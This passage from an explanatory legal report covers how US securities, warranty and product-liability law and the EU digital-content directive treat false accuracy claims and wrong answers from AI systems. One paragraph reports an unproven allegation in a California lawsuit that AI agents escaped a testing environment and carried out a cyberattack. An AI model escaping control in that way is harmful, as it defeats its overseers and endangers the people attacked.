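Liability under all of these provisions requires a material falsehood or omission. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The 97 percent figure is almost certainly material if the company sells only the customer-service model, but it may be immaterial if the model is a minor free feature of a large company's email program.

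A chatbot's error can matter to investors even if it hardly matters to users. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional demonstration, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Few users would have lost anything by believing the answer, but investors apparently took it as evidence that Google's product was behind competing ones.

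A company may also mislead investors by leaving something out. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil that an approaching United Nations shipping rule would restrict, and investors sued because the company had not discussed the rule. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on false statements, even if SEC regulations required the disclosure. A half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it omits, still violates that part of the rule.

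An AI company can therefore usually stay silent about its model's error rate without violating that part of the rule. If it writes "we halved our error rate this year" without mentioning that it removed the medical questions from the test, it has told a half-truth. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require in a registration statement. The SEC can also punish a company for leaving a required disclosure out of a periodic report.

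Warnings can also be half-truths. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI systems acting on their own among its risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), and Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in it. A long list helps a company only if the company is honest about what has already happened. For example, "Our models may give wrong answers, which could cost us customers" is misleading if the company's largest customer has just left for that reason. A federal appeals court applied this principle in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, even though Google had already discovered a privacy flaw.

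*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) sets out how Section 11 treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued it over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still lead to liability if:

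- the speaker does not hold the opinion
- it contains a false fact
- it omits facts about the speaker's knowledge or inquiries, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume

An AI company might write, "We believe our model is reliable enough for hospitals." If it honestly believes this after careful tests in several hospitals, the sentence is not a false statement of fact, even if the model later fails in other hospitals. The sentence is probably misleading if nobody ever tested the model on hospital records, because investors would assume that such a test had been done. If the company adds "because it passed 10,000 clinical tests", it is liable for that number as for any other fact. Putting "we believe" in front of an accuracy rate is unlikely to turn it into an opinion.

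In 1995, Congress gave forecasts more protection by adding a safe harbour to the securities statutes. Private plaintiffs cannot recover for a public company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. An AI company's statement that it expects its next model to make half as many errors qualifies as a forecast, but a statement that its current model makes half as many errors as last year's does not, because it describes the present.

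The safe harbour does not apply to SEC enforcement, companies that are not yet public or initial public offerings. Anthropic could not use it for forecasts in the registration statement for its listing but can use it for those it makes as a public company. A start-up cannot use it for its presentations to venture capitalists, though courts may still consider any warnings it gave.

### Cases about exaggerated AI claims

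The SEC's first cases over what it calls "AI washing" concerned investment advisers. In March 2024, Delphia and Global Predictions settled charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Delphia told clients that it fed their personal data into an AI system that chose investments, but it had never built that capability. It made misleading statements from August 2019 to August 2023, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The penalties were $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, according to CFO Brew (2024). Neither company admitted or denied the charges.

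The SEC brought both cases under the Investment Advisers Act, which governs what advisers tell their clients, and it needed to show only negligence. Later in 2024, it settled with Rimar Capital, an adviser that had exaggerated its use of AI for automated trading. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) notes that the settlement also covered Rimar's parent company, its chief executive and a board member.

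Presto Automation was a listed company that sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had described its product as eliminating the need for human order-taking, although most orders required a human to intervene. Presto had also failed to disclose that some of its early systems ran on another company's speech recognition. The SEC relied on section 17(a)(2) and the rules on public companies' reports, none of which requires scienter. It imposed no financial penalty, citing Presto's financial condition and its cooperation.

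Nate was a start-up that promised its app would complete purchases on any shopping site automatically. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger claimed automation rates above 90 percent when the true rate was effectively zero, and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, which require intent and carry up to 20 years in prison each.

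A company accused of lying to investors about how it produces its output cannot defend itself by showing that the output is accurate. Presto's drive-through diners could receive the right meal and Nate's customers the right shoes, but investors were still misled, because a business that pays a person to handle each order has very different costs from one that uses software.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel groups the Nate case with older technology frauds, including one over a medical implant with a component that was a non-functioning piece of plastic. In each case the company claimed its technology could do something that it could not do, or could do only by means the company concealed. The SEC did not need new law for AI. Still, most of the cases concern whether an AI system existed or did the work, which is easier to prove than an overstated accuracy rate.

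The Kubient case was closer to a dispute about an AI product's performance. Before its 2020 public offering, the advertising company told investors that its AI tool had detected fraudulent traffic in customer tests, but the company had not run those tests. Its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also sued the former finance chief and the former head of the board's audit committee.

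Shareholders have brought their own cases about performance. In 2023, a federal court in Ohio let part of a suit proceed against Upstart, whose AI model assesses borrowers. It held that Upstart's claims of a significant advantage over traditional credit scoring were specific enough to mislead. Apple faces a suit over a more capable version of its assistant Siri, which it announced in June 2024 and postponed in March 2025. The shareholder Eric Tucker, who sued in June 2025, alleges that Apple had no working prototype when it made the announcement. Apple's statements about future features may qualify for the safe harbour for forecasts, but any implication that the features already worked would not.

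Corporate Compliance Insights says that lawsuits are increasing and that the SEC and Justice Department treat exaggerated AI claims as ordinary fraud. But the number of suits does not show how often AI companies mislead investors, because shareholders tend to sue after a share price falls, and many suits end in dismissal or settlement without a ruling on whether the statement was false.

### Why a misled user cannot use these rules

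Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 concern what a company tells investors about its system, so a false answer to a user does not normally breach them. Suppose a developer overstates its chatbot's accuracy in a registration statement, and a patient is injured after following the chatbot's wrong advice. A shareholder who bought in the offering can sue under Section 11 if the shares lose value when the truth emerges. The patient can use Section 11 only if they also bought shares, and can recover only the loss on those shares, however serious the injury. Rule 10b-5 likewise requires a purchase or sale of securities.

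A chatbot's answer about an investment can fall within securities law. If a broker's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a fund has never lost money and the customer buys it, the SEC could argue that the broker negligently obtained money through a false statement. A private claim under Rule 10b-5 would be harder because the customer would need to prove scienter and show that the broker made the statement. *Janus v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) defines the maker of a statement as the person with ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. Nobody chose the chatbot's specific words, although the broker did choose to have it answer customers on the firm's behalf.

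A hallucination can also end up in a company's own filing. If an employee uses a language model to draft a registration statement and the model generates a false, material sales figure, the company is strictly liable for it under Section 11. Blaming the software would not excuse the company, just as it did not excuse the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. Supplying the drafting tool does not by itself put the developer on Section 11's list of defendants.

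### What other accuracy laws could borrow

A legislature could apply the structure of Section 11 to claims about AI systems outside the securities market. It could require a developer to file a statement of its model's error rate and make the developer strictly liable if the figure is materially false. Those who vouch for the figure, such as testing firms, would also be liable but would have a due-diligence defence, which would give them a reason to repeat the developer's tests. Advertising law already requires substantiation, but it does not give outside testers this incentive.

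Strict liability would be workable only if the statement were as precise as a set of accounts, with the same details that a deployer should get from a supplier before repeating an accuracy figure. Section 11 also caps damages at the price of the security. A comparable cap for a chatbot might be the subscription fee, which would do little to compensate an injured patient. A duty modeled on Section 11 therefore suits false claims about a system better than harm caused by its answers.

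A registration statement describes a company at one moment, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Periodic reports address this problem. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. They must also take responsibility for the procedures that bring information to them. A similar certification for error rates would make it harder for executives to avoid learning about poor test results.

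However, a company that is liable for what it discloses has a reason to say less or to bury the useful facts among warnings. Under *Macquarie*, a company that stays silent is largely safe from liability under Rule 10b-5, but separate reporting rules force companies to speak. A law that punished only false accuracy claims would encourage AI developers to make no such claims, so it would also need to require them to publish accuracy figures.

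### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have already passed laws that require some AI developers to publish information and ban them from making false statements, but only about catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

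SB 53 could cover a blog post or testimony to legislators because, unlike securities law, it does not require the statement to affect anyone's investment. But its subject is catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An advertised hallucination rate will usually fall outside the Act, as will nearly every false answer.

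The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Honest belief without reasonable grounds is therefore no defence. The standard is close to negligence and resembles the due-diligence defence that Section 11 gives directors but not the issuer. For example, a developer that had run no serious test would violate the Act by announcing that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, even if it believed the claim.

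According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception during the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue is banned from misstating catastrophic risk but faces no civil penalty under the Act for doing so. Even for a large developer, $1 million is a weak deterrent, given that Anthropic raised about 80,000 times as much in its public offering.

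The duty to publish is probably the stronger part of the law. Large developers must publish their safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use. These documents give investigators specific statements to check, and the law protects employees who report violations. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it does not require an executive to certify the documents.

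Public enforcement of the ban is hard to find. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped from a testing environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The allegations remain unproven. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law may be easier to use, since it has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion and requires no proof that a company intended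 to deceive.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same ban and exception. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, which replaced most of its text with language close to California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and creates no private right to sue.

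New York also assigns implementation of the Act to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department will have broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their identity and ownership, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. The filing resembles securities registration in form but doesn't cover the accuracy of a developer's models.

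Both statutes preserve duties under other laws, so a false safety claim in a registration statement could lead to a state penalty and a Section 11 suit. Congress could still override the state rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws in March 2026, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

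## Warranties and contractual promises of accuracy

People who buy an AI company's product have rights under their contract with the seller, chiefly through warranties, which are promises about what the product is or does. A seller breaches a warranty if the product does not match the promise, however honest and careful the seller was. For example, if a company sells a legal search tool as covering the courts of all 50 states and it covers only 48, the buyer can claim the difference in value, even if the company had good reason to think the tool covered all 50.

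In the United States, the main warranty rules for goods are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state except Louisiana has enacted with some variations.

### What a buyer has to prove

An express warranty comes from the seller's own words or conduct. Under *Section 2-313*, the Massachusetts General Court's text of the rule, a seller creates one by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty. Opinion and praise do not count, much like puffery in advertising law.

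The buyer of an AI system must prove what the seller said, that the statement formed part of the deal, that the system does not match it, and what the mismatch cost. Under the official comments to the rule, which appear in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the buyer can establish the second point without proving reliance. If the seller claims that a statement made during the bargaining played no part in the deal, the seller must prove it. A Hawaii court applied this to a crane whose seller had promised 30-inch treads and delivered 24-inch ones. The same court held that advertisements created no warranty where nothing showed that the buyer had known of them.

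Technical specifications can count as a description, so a model's documentation may contain warranties. A sales demonstration may count as a sample, though a court would have to decide whether the seller was showing the standard the product would meet or only illustrating what it does. A deployer may also be bound by the developer's test results if it shows them to customers to win a contract. In *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977), summarised in OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*, the court held that a seller who brings a third party's statement into the bargaining can be bound by it. A promise that a chatbot makes in an answer, such as compensation for mistakes, raises the separate question of whether the company made that promise at all.

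The warranty of merchantability applies even if the seller says nothing about the product. Under section 2-314, which the University of Delaware's *Delaware Statutes* reproduces, a merchant who deals in goods of that kind impliedly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purposes and would "pass without objection in the trade". The buyer must prove what an ordinary product of that kind does and that this one falls short, so one wrong answer proves little. If the hallucination rates in the Stanford study of legal research tools were normal for the trade in 2024, a tool that hallucinated on a fifth of queries may have been merchantable, though few lawyers would have called it reliable. The standard rises as competing products improve.

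Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. The buyer must prove that the seller had reason to know the purpose, that the buyer relied on the seller's skill or judgment to choose something suitable, and that the product was unsuitable. If a hospital tells a supplier that it needs software to check drug doses for newborns, and the supplier recommends a model that works well only for adults, the supplier is liable. A hospital that picked the model itself from a published ranking has no such claim. This warranty applies more readily to deployers than to developers, since a developer that sells access through a website seldom knows what a particular customer needs.

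### How sellers exclude warranties and limit damages

Sellers can easily exclude both implied warranties. Section 2-316, in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, requires a written exclusion of merchantability to mention the word and be conspicuous, and an exclusion of fitness to be in writing and conspicuous. The need to be conspicuous is one reason developers print their disclaimers in capitals. Anthropic tells users in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that it is using capitals "to make sure that you see it". Words such as "as is" also usually exclude both warranties. A buyer who tests a product thoroughly, or refuses to test it, loses the implied warranties for any defect that a test should have revealed.

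An express warranty is harder to disclaim than an implied one. If a contract makes a promise and also disclaims it, and a court cannot reasonably reconcile the two, the disclaimer has no effect. The official comments justify this rule on the ground that buyers are unlikely to pay a real price for a "pseudo-obligation". If a contract describes a system as 98 percent accurate but elsewhere disclaims all warranties, the seller is still bound by the 98 percent figure.

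The buyer may lose that protection if the figure appears only in a sales email. Under section 2-202, a party cannot use an earlier promise to contradict a final written contract, or to add to one that the parties meant to be complete. Many sellers therefore include a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement, as OpenAI does in its *Terms of Use* (2026). A business buyer that cares about an accuracy figure should have it written into the contract.

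A seller that cannot escape a warranty can still limit the damages for breaching it. Section 2-719, which Delaware enacted in the form shown in Justia's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* (2014), lets the parties restrict the buyer to repayment of the price. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a bug in Timberline's software made a construction company's bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited damages to the price of the software, although Timberline had already known of the bug. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, and they presume that a limit is unconscionable if it excludes damages for bodily injury from consumer goods.

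Congress restricted disclaimers in 1975 with the Magnuson-Moss Act, which imposes requirements on manufacturers and others who warrant their goods, according to a Lumen Learning business-law textbook. A company that gives consumers a written warranty cannot disclaim the implied ones. If it labels its warranty "limited", the most it can do is limit the implied warranties to a reasonable period. But the Act does not require a written warranty, so a company can avoid the restriction by not giving one. The Act also covers only tangible consumer products, so it could apply to a talking toy that contains a language model, but almost certainly not to a chatbot subscription.

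### Goods or a service

Article 2 applies to "transactions in goods", meaning movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated a computer program as goods because the seller put it on a disk and sold it like any other product. Most companies now supply AI over the internet without giving customers a copy of the model. Courts have often treated software supplied this way as a service. When a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which predominates.

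If the system is a service, the buyer generally doesn't get the implied warranties that come with goods. A service provider's default duty is to take reasonable care, so the buyer must identify something the supplier did badly, whereas a buyer of goods need only show that the goods are substandard. Express promises bind the supplier in both cases, because breach of contract does not depend on fault. The official comments leave courts free to apply Article 2's rules to other transactions, but a buyer can't count on them doing so. A model that a company downloads and runs on its own computers looks more like goods, but developers usually give such models away, and a transfer without a price is not a sale.

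### Three promises about accuracy

The legal effect of a false answer depends on what the supplier promised. For example, a supplier might promise that its system "answers tax questions", is "98 percent accurate on this test", or "uses only your documents".

A court would more likely read "answers tax questions" as a description of what the product is for than as a promise that every answer will be right, since nobody expects a tax handbook to be free of errors. On that reading, the buyer would have to show that the system fails so often, or on such basic questions, that the description is untrue. If the supplier promised that the system "answers every tax question correctly", each false answer would be a breach. A person harmed by a single hallucination needs a promise that broad to show a breach, and a well-advised supplier will not give it.

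The supplier promises only a rate of 98 percent, which allows one wrong answer in 50. The promise also covers only the named test, so the supplier does not breach it if the system scores 98 percent on that test but 80 percent on the buyer's own questions. To check the promise, the buyer must rerun the test on the version it received, and the contract should make clear whether later versions must reach the same score. A supplier could also keep the promise with a model that had seen the test questions in training. The figure would then be true but nearly worthless, and the buyer would need advertising or fraud law to challenge it.

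"Uses only your documents" is a promise about how every answer is produced. A single statement from another source breaches it, even if the statement is true, but a false statement copied faithfully from the buyer's own staff handbook does not. No language model can keep this promise literally, because it learned to write from other people's text. A sensible contract would therefore require every factual statement in an answer to have support in the documents. None of the systems that Das and colleagues tested would have met even that requirement in every answer.

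### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim the accuracy of their systems' answers in their terms for individuals and businesses. The table compares the terms for customers outside Europe.

| Terms | Promise about performance | Limit on damages | Cover for claims by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
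| OpenAI, businesses | The service materially conforms to its documentation | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property only |
| Anthropic, individuals | None | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property only |

The promise to businesses comes from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. A customer might use it if the documentation gave a definite accuracy figure, because the agreement's disclaimer is expressly subject to that promise. The limit on damages does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the 12-month limit.

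These terms leave most of the cost of a false answer with the deployer. Suppose a deployer pays Anthropic $40,000 a year for the model behind an AI payroll adviser, and the adviser's mistakes cost the deployer's clients $2 million. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the deployer could recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, and nothing for lost profits. The limit applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Anthropic would also not have to defend the deployer against its clients' claims, because it promises a defense only against intellectual property claims. OpenAI goes further and requires business customers to indemnify it (cover its losses and legal costs) for claims related to the applications they build.

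Anthropic also requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat this warning almost word for word, so the deployer's customer also receives the developer's disclaimer. Specialised products carry similar terms. OpenAI's *Service Terms* tell clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and not to rely on it primarily or solely when making decisions about patients. They also forbid using the product to analyse medical images, so a hospital would find it very hard to claim that OpenAI had warranted the product for that purpose.

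Specialised sellers can promise more when they can check the result. Intuit has for years promised TurboTax users that it will pay the penalties and interest if a calculation error leads to a tax penalty. It can test the arithmetic thoroughly before each tax season and estimate what the promise will cost. The promise does not cover every piece of tax advice.

Developers often promise more in their marketing than in their contracts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compare developers' product descriptions with their disclaimers in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* Microsoft invited people to use its Bing chatbot to "Get an actual answer", but elsewhere warned them that its responses might sound convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate. A user who claimed that this phrase was an express warranty would probably lose, because it is vague and a free user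 has not bought anything. A business that paid for a system described as "accurate on 98 percent of tax questions" would have a much stronger case, even against a similar disclaimer.

### The European Union's Digital Content Directive

European consumers have a warranty that the seller cannot simply disclaim. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) requires member states to give consumers rights when digital content or a digital service does not conform to the contract. According to ECC Finland's *Digital content and services*, the directive's rules have applied since January 1, 2022. They cover both cloud services and downloaded software, so the American dispute over goods and services hardly matters here.

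The product must match the contract's description and be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known and the trader accepted. It must also have the quality and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Public statements, including those of companies earlier in the supply chain, count towards that expectation, so a developer's advertising can raise the standard a deployer must meet. For a continuous service such as a chatbot subscription, the trader must generally prove that the service met these requirements.

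If it did not conform, the consumer can demand that the trader fix it and, if the trader does not, can have the price reduced or end the contract. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. It also lets a trader that has paid for another company's failure seek redress from that company under national law.

A contract term that takes away these rights does not bind the consumer. A trader can supply something below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A general warning in the terms of use about mistakes would not meet that requirement.

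Both developers have rewritten their terms accordingly. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care in its *Europe Terms of Use*, acknowledges the consumer's legal guarantee and applies the $100 limit only to business use. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary still offers the service "as is" in its September 2025 consumer terms and limits damages to the greater of six months' fees and €100. It makes an exception for the consumer's rights to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described.

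The directive also protects consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. It therefore probably applies to a developer that trains its models on free users' conversations.

Not every hallucination is a breach. Like merchantability, the standard depends on what is normal and reasonably expected, and a developer will argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. OpenAI gives European users almost the same accuracy warning as Americans. Courts have not settled whether such warnings lower what consumers can reasonably expect or describe a shortcoming that each consumer must separately accept. The second reading fits the directive better, because the directive would achieve little if sellers could lower the standard by saying they do not meet it.

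### Who can use a warranty, and what a mandatory one would change

Warranty law works well for a buyer that can define accuracy and bargain for it, because the parties can then agree on a standard without a legislator having to set one. A bank buying a system to answer questions about its mortgages can write its own test, set a pass mark for every new version, and negotiate a damages limit based on its likely losses. The supplier can charge for the risk or refuse to take it on.

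Most people who receive AI answers cannot do this. American free users have bought nothing, and paying subscribers accept standard terms that they cannot negotiate. Strangers to the contract usually have no claim. Section 2-318 extends a seller's warranties to some of them, but in many states only to the buyer's household members and guests, and only for bodily injury. Mark Lemley could not have relied on a warranty against OpenAI over the false statement about him, because OpenAI had made the user no promise for his benefit.

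A legislature could help subscribers by making a warranty mandatory, as American law already does for some products. Delaware's law on assistive devices for people with disabilities, outlined in Justia's *Assistive Technology Device Warranties and Consumer Protection* (2012), provides for replacement or refund and voids waivers. Maine's version of section 2-313 instead treats a merchant's description of consumer goods as a statement that they are fit for ordinary purposes, according to PocketLaw's *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*. This turns an implied warranty into an express one, which is harder to disclaim.

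The effect of such a law on AI would depend mostly on what it required sellers to warrant. A warranty that every answer is true would make sellers liable for every false answer, so they would raise prices, withdraw free versions or have their systems refuse difficult questions. Sellers could afford a warranty of ordinary quality, but it would rarely help someone harmed by a single mistake. A more practical law would hold sellers to the specific claims they already make, such as a test score or a promise to use only certain sources, and void any term that takes those claims back. Like a duty based on Section 11, it would also need to require sellers to state an accuracy figure, because otherwise they could avoid liability by making no claims.

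The legislature would still have to allow for known weaknesses. Delaware's rule for homes in shared developments (Justia, *Exclusion or modification of implied warranties of quality*, 2023) makes a general disclaimer ineffective against residential buyers. The uniform act behind it lets the seller disclaim a specified defect in a document that the buyer signs. Under a similar rule, an AI supplier could disclaim accuracy on questions about last month's tax changes, but not accuracy in general, so buyers would learn from the disclaimer which answers may be unreliable.

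The law would also have to stop sellers from limiting the remedy to a refund. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and incurs a $5,000 tax penalty because of a false answer, a warranty that returns the $20 gives the seller little reason to improve the system.

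## Product liability when a wrong answer causes injury

Someone who is seriously injured by following a chatbot's advice may have a claim under product liability law, which lets people sue the manufacturer of a defective product even if they never bought it. Courts generally refuse to enforce disclaimers against people injured by a new product. In the United States, product liability is state law. Judges developed it with the help of the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 402A of the second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) made sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the sellers had been careful. An injured user of an AI system must therefore show that the system is a product and that it was defective.

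### Three kinds of defect

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that calculates insulin doses.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and liability for it is fully strict. If a faulty installation corrupts one hospital's copy of a dosing program so that it doubles every dose, a patient injured there doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

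A design defect affects every copy of a product. For example, a program might calculate a dose even when the nurse has left out the patient's weight. Under the third Restatement (1998), the patient must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the program was not reasonably safe without it. Here the alternative is easy to build, since the program could require a weight before calculating a dose.

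A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. If the program is unreliable for newborns and the company does not say so, the patient must prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it.

Design and warning claims are similar to negligence claims because the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. California's rule is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by proving that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or can instead prove that the design caused the injury. The maker must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

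A hallucination is probably not a manufacturing defect, although a claimant could argue that it is one because the developer intended the model to give true answers. Every user gets the same model, it runs as the developer trained it, and some false answers are a predictable result of that training. Most claims over wrong answers will therefore concern design or warnings. A notice that the system can make mistakes will not always defeat these claims, because it may not cover the particular danger, and under the third Restatement a warning is no substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available.

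### Section 402B and false claims about a product

Under section 402B of the second Restatement, a seller that publicly misstates a material fact about the character or quality of its goods is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement, even if the seller was honest and careful. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the makers of a golf-training device stated on its carton that it was completely safe and that the ball would not hit the player. The ball struck a 13-year-old boy on the temple, and the California Supreme Court held the makers liable.

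An AI company could face the same liability if it advertised that its symptom checker never misses a heart attack, and a man with chest pain stayed at home because the checker had diagnosed indigestion. An advertised accuracy rate would help him less, because even a true rate allows for some wrong answers. If the rate was false, he must still show that he would have gone to hospital if he had known the real one.

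Section 402B is the closest American product law comes to a strict duty of accuracy, but it covers only statements about a system, not the system's answers. Not every state has adopted it. It also applies only to "chattels" (movable goods), so a lawsuit over an online service faces the same obstacle as one under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code.

### Mushroom guides and flight charts

American courts have already considered injuries caused by false information. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected all their claims against the American publisher.

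The court held that a book's paper and print can be a product, but not its ideas and expression. It feared that strict liability for ideas would deter people from writing about any activity in which a reader might get hurt. The readers proposed limiting liability to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but the court thought that line impossible to draw. It rejected their section 402B claim for the same reasons as their main claim. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books, and Putnam had neither written nor edited this one.

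The readers' best argument came from several cases against Jeppesen, a publisher of charts for pilots, in which courts had treated the charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for landing at Las Vegas showed two views at the same size although one covered five times the distance of the other. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out the highest ground near the landing site. Jeppesen was liable in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) even though it had accurately reproduced the government's faulty landing procedure.

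The Ninth Circuit said that a flight chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like the compass.

A chatbot has something in common with both. Like the encyclopedia, it supplies prose on almost any subject. Strict liability for every sentence might also lead developers to block medical questions, as a mandatory warranty of every answer might. But the publisher's excuse applies poorly to a developer, because Putnam bought finished copies of someone else's book, while a developer trains the model that writes the answer, can test it on thousands of questions and can change how it responds.

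The comparison with flight charts is also imperfect, because a chart has one purpose and anyone can check it against the terrain. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), Jeppesen argued that it was providing a service, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument because the company mass-produced its charts. An AI developer likewise supplies one model to millions of people, but the model generates each answer for a single user.

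Whether a compass or the encyclopedia is the better comparison depends on what the company offers the system to do. An app that identifies a mushroom from a photograph and labels it edible is like a compass, because the user relies on it to make the identification. Someone who asks a general chatbot to describe edible mushrooms, and then goes looking for them, is using it like the encyclopedia. Sending the same chatbot a photograph falls in between, and a court could consider whether the company had promoted the chatbot for identifying plants and fungi or had trained it to decline such requests.

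### Chatbots in American courts since *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous, partly because the characters passed themselves off as real people. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

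On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed the product claims to continue. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker.

The ruling binds no other court, and the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she declined to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI has since settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, so an appeal court is unlikely to review her reasoning. But the ruling fits a wider trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares it with social media addiction litigation, where courts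 have examined what particular features do instead of deciding whether a whole platform is a product or a service.

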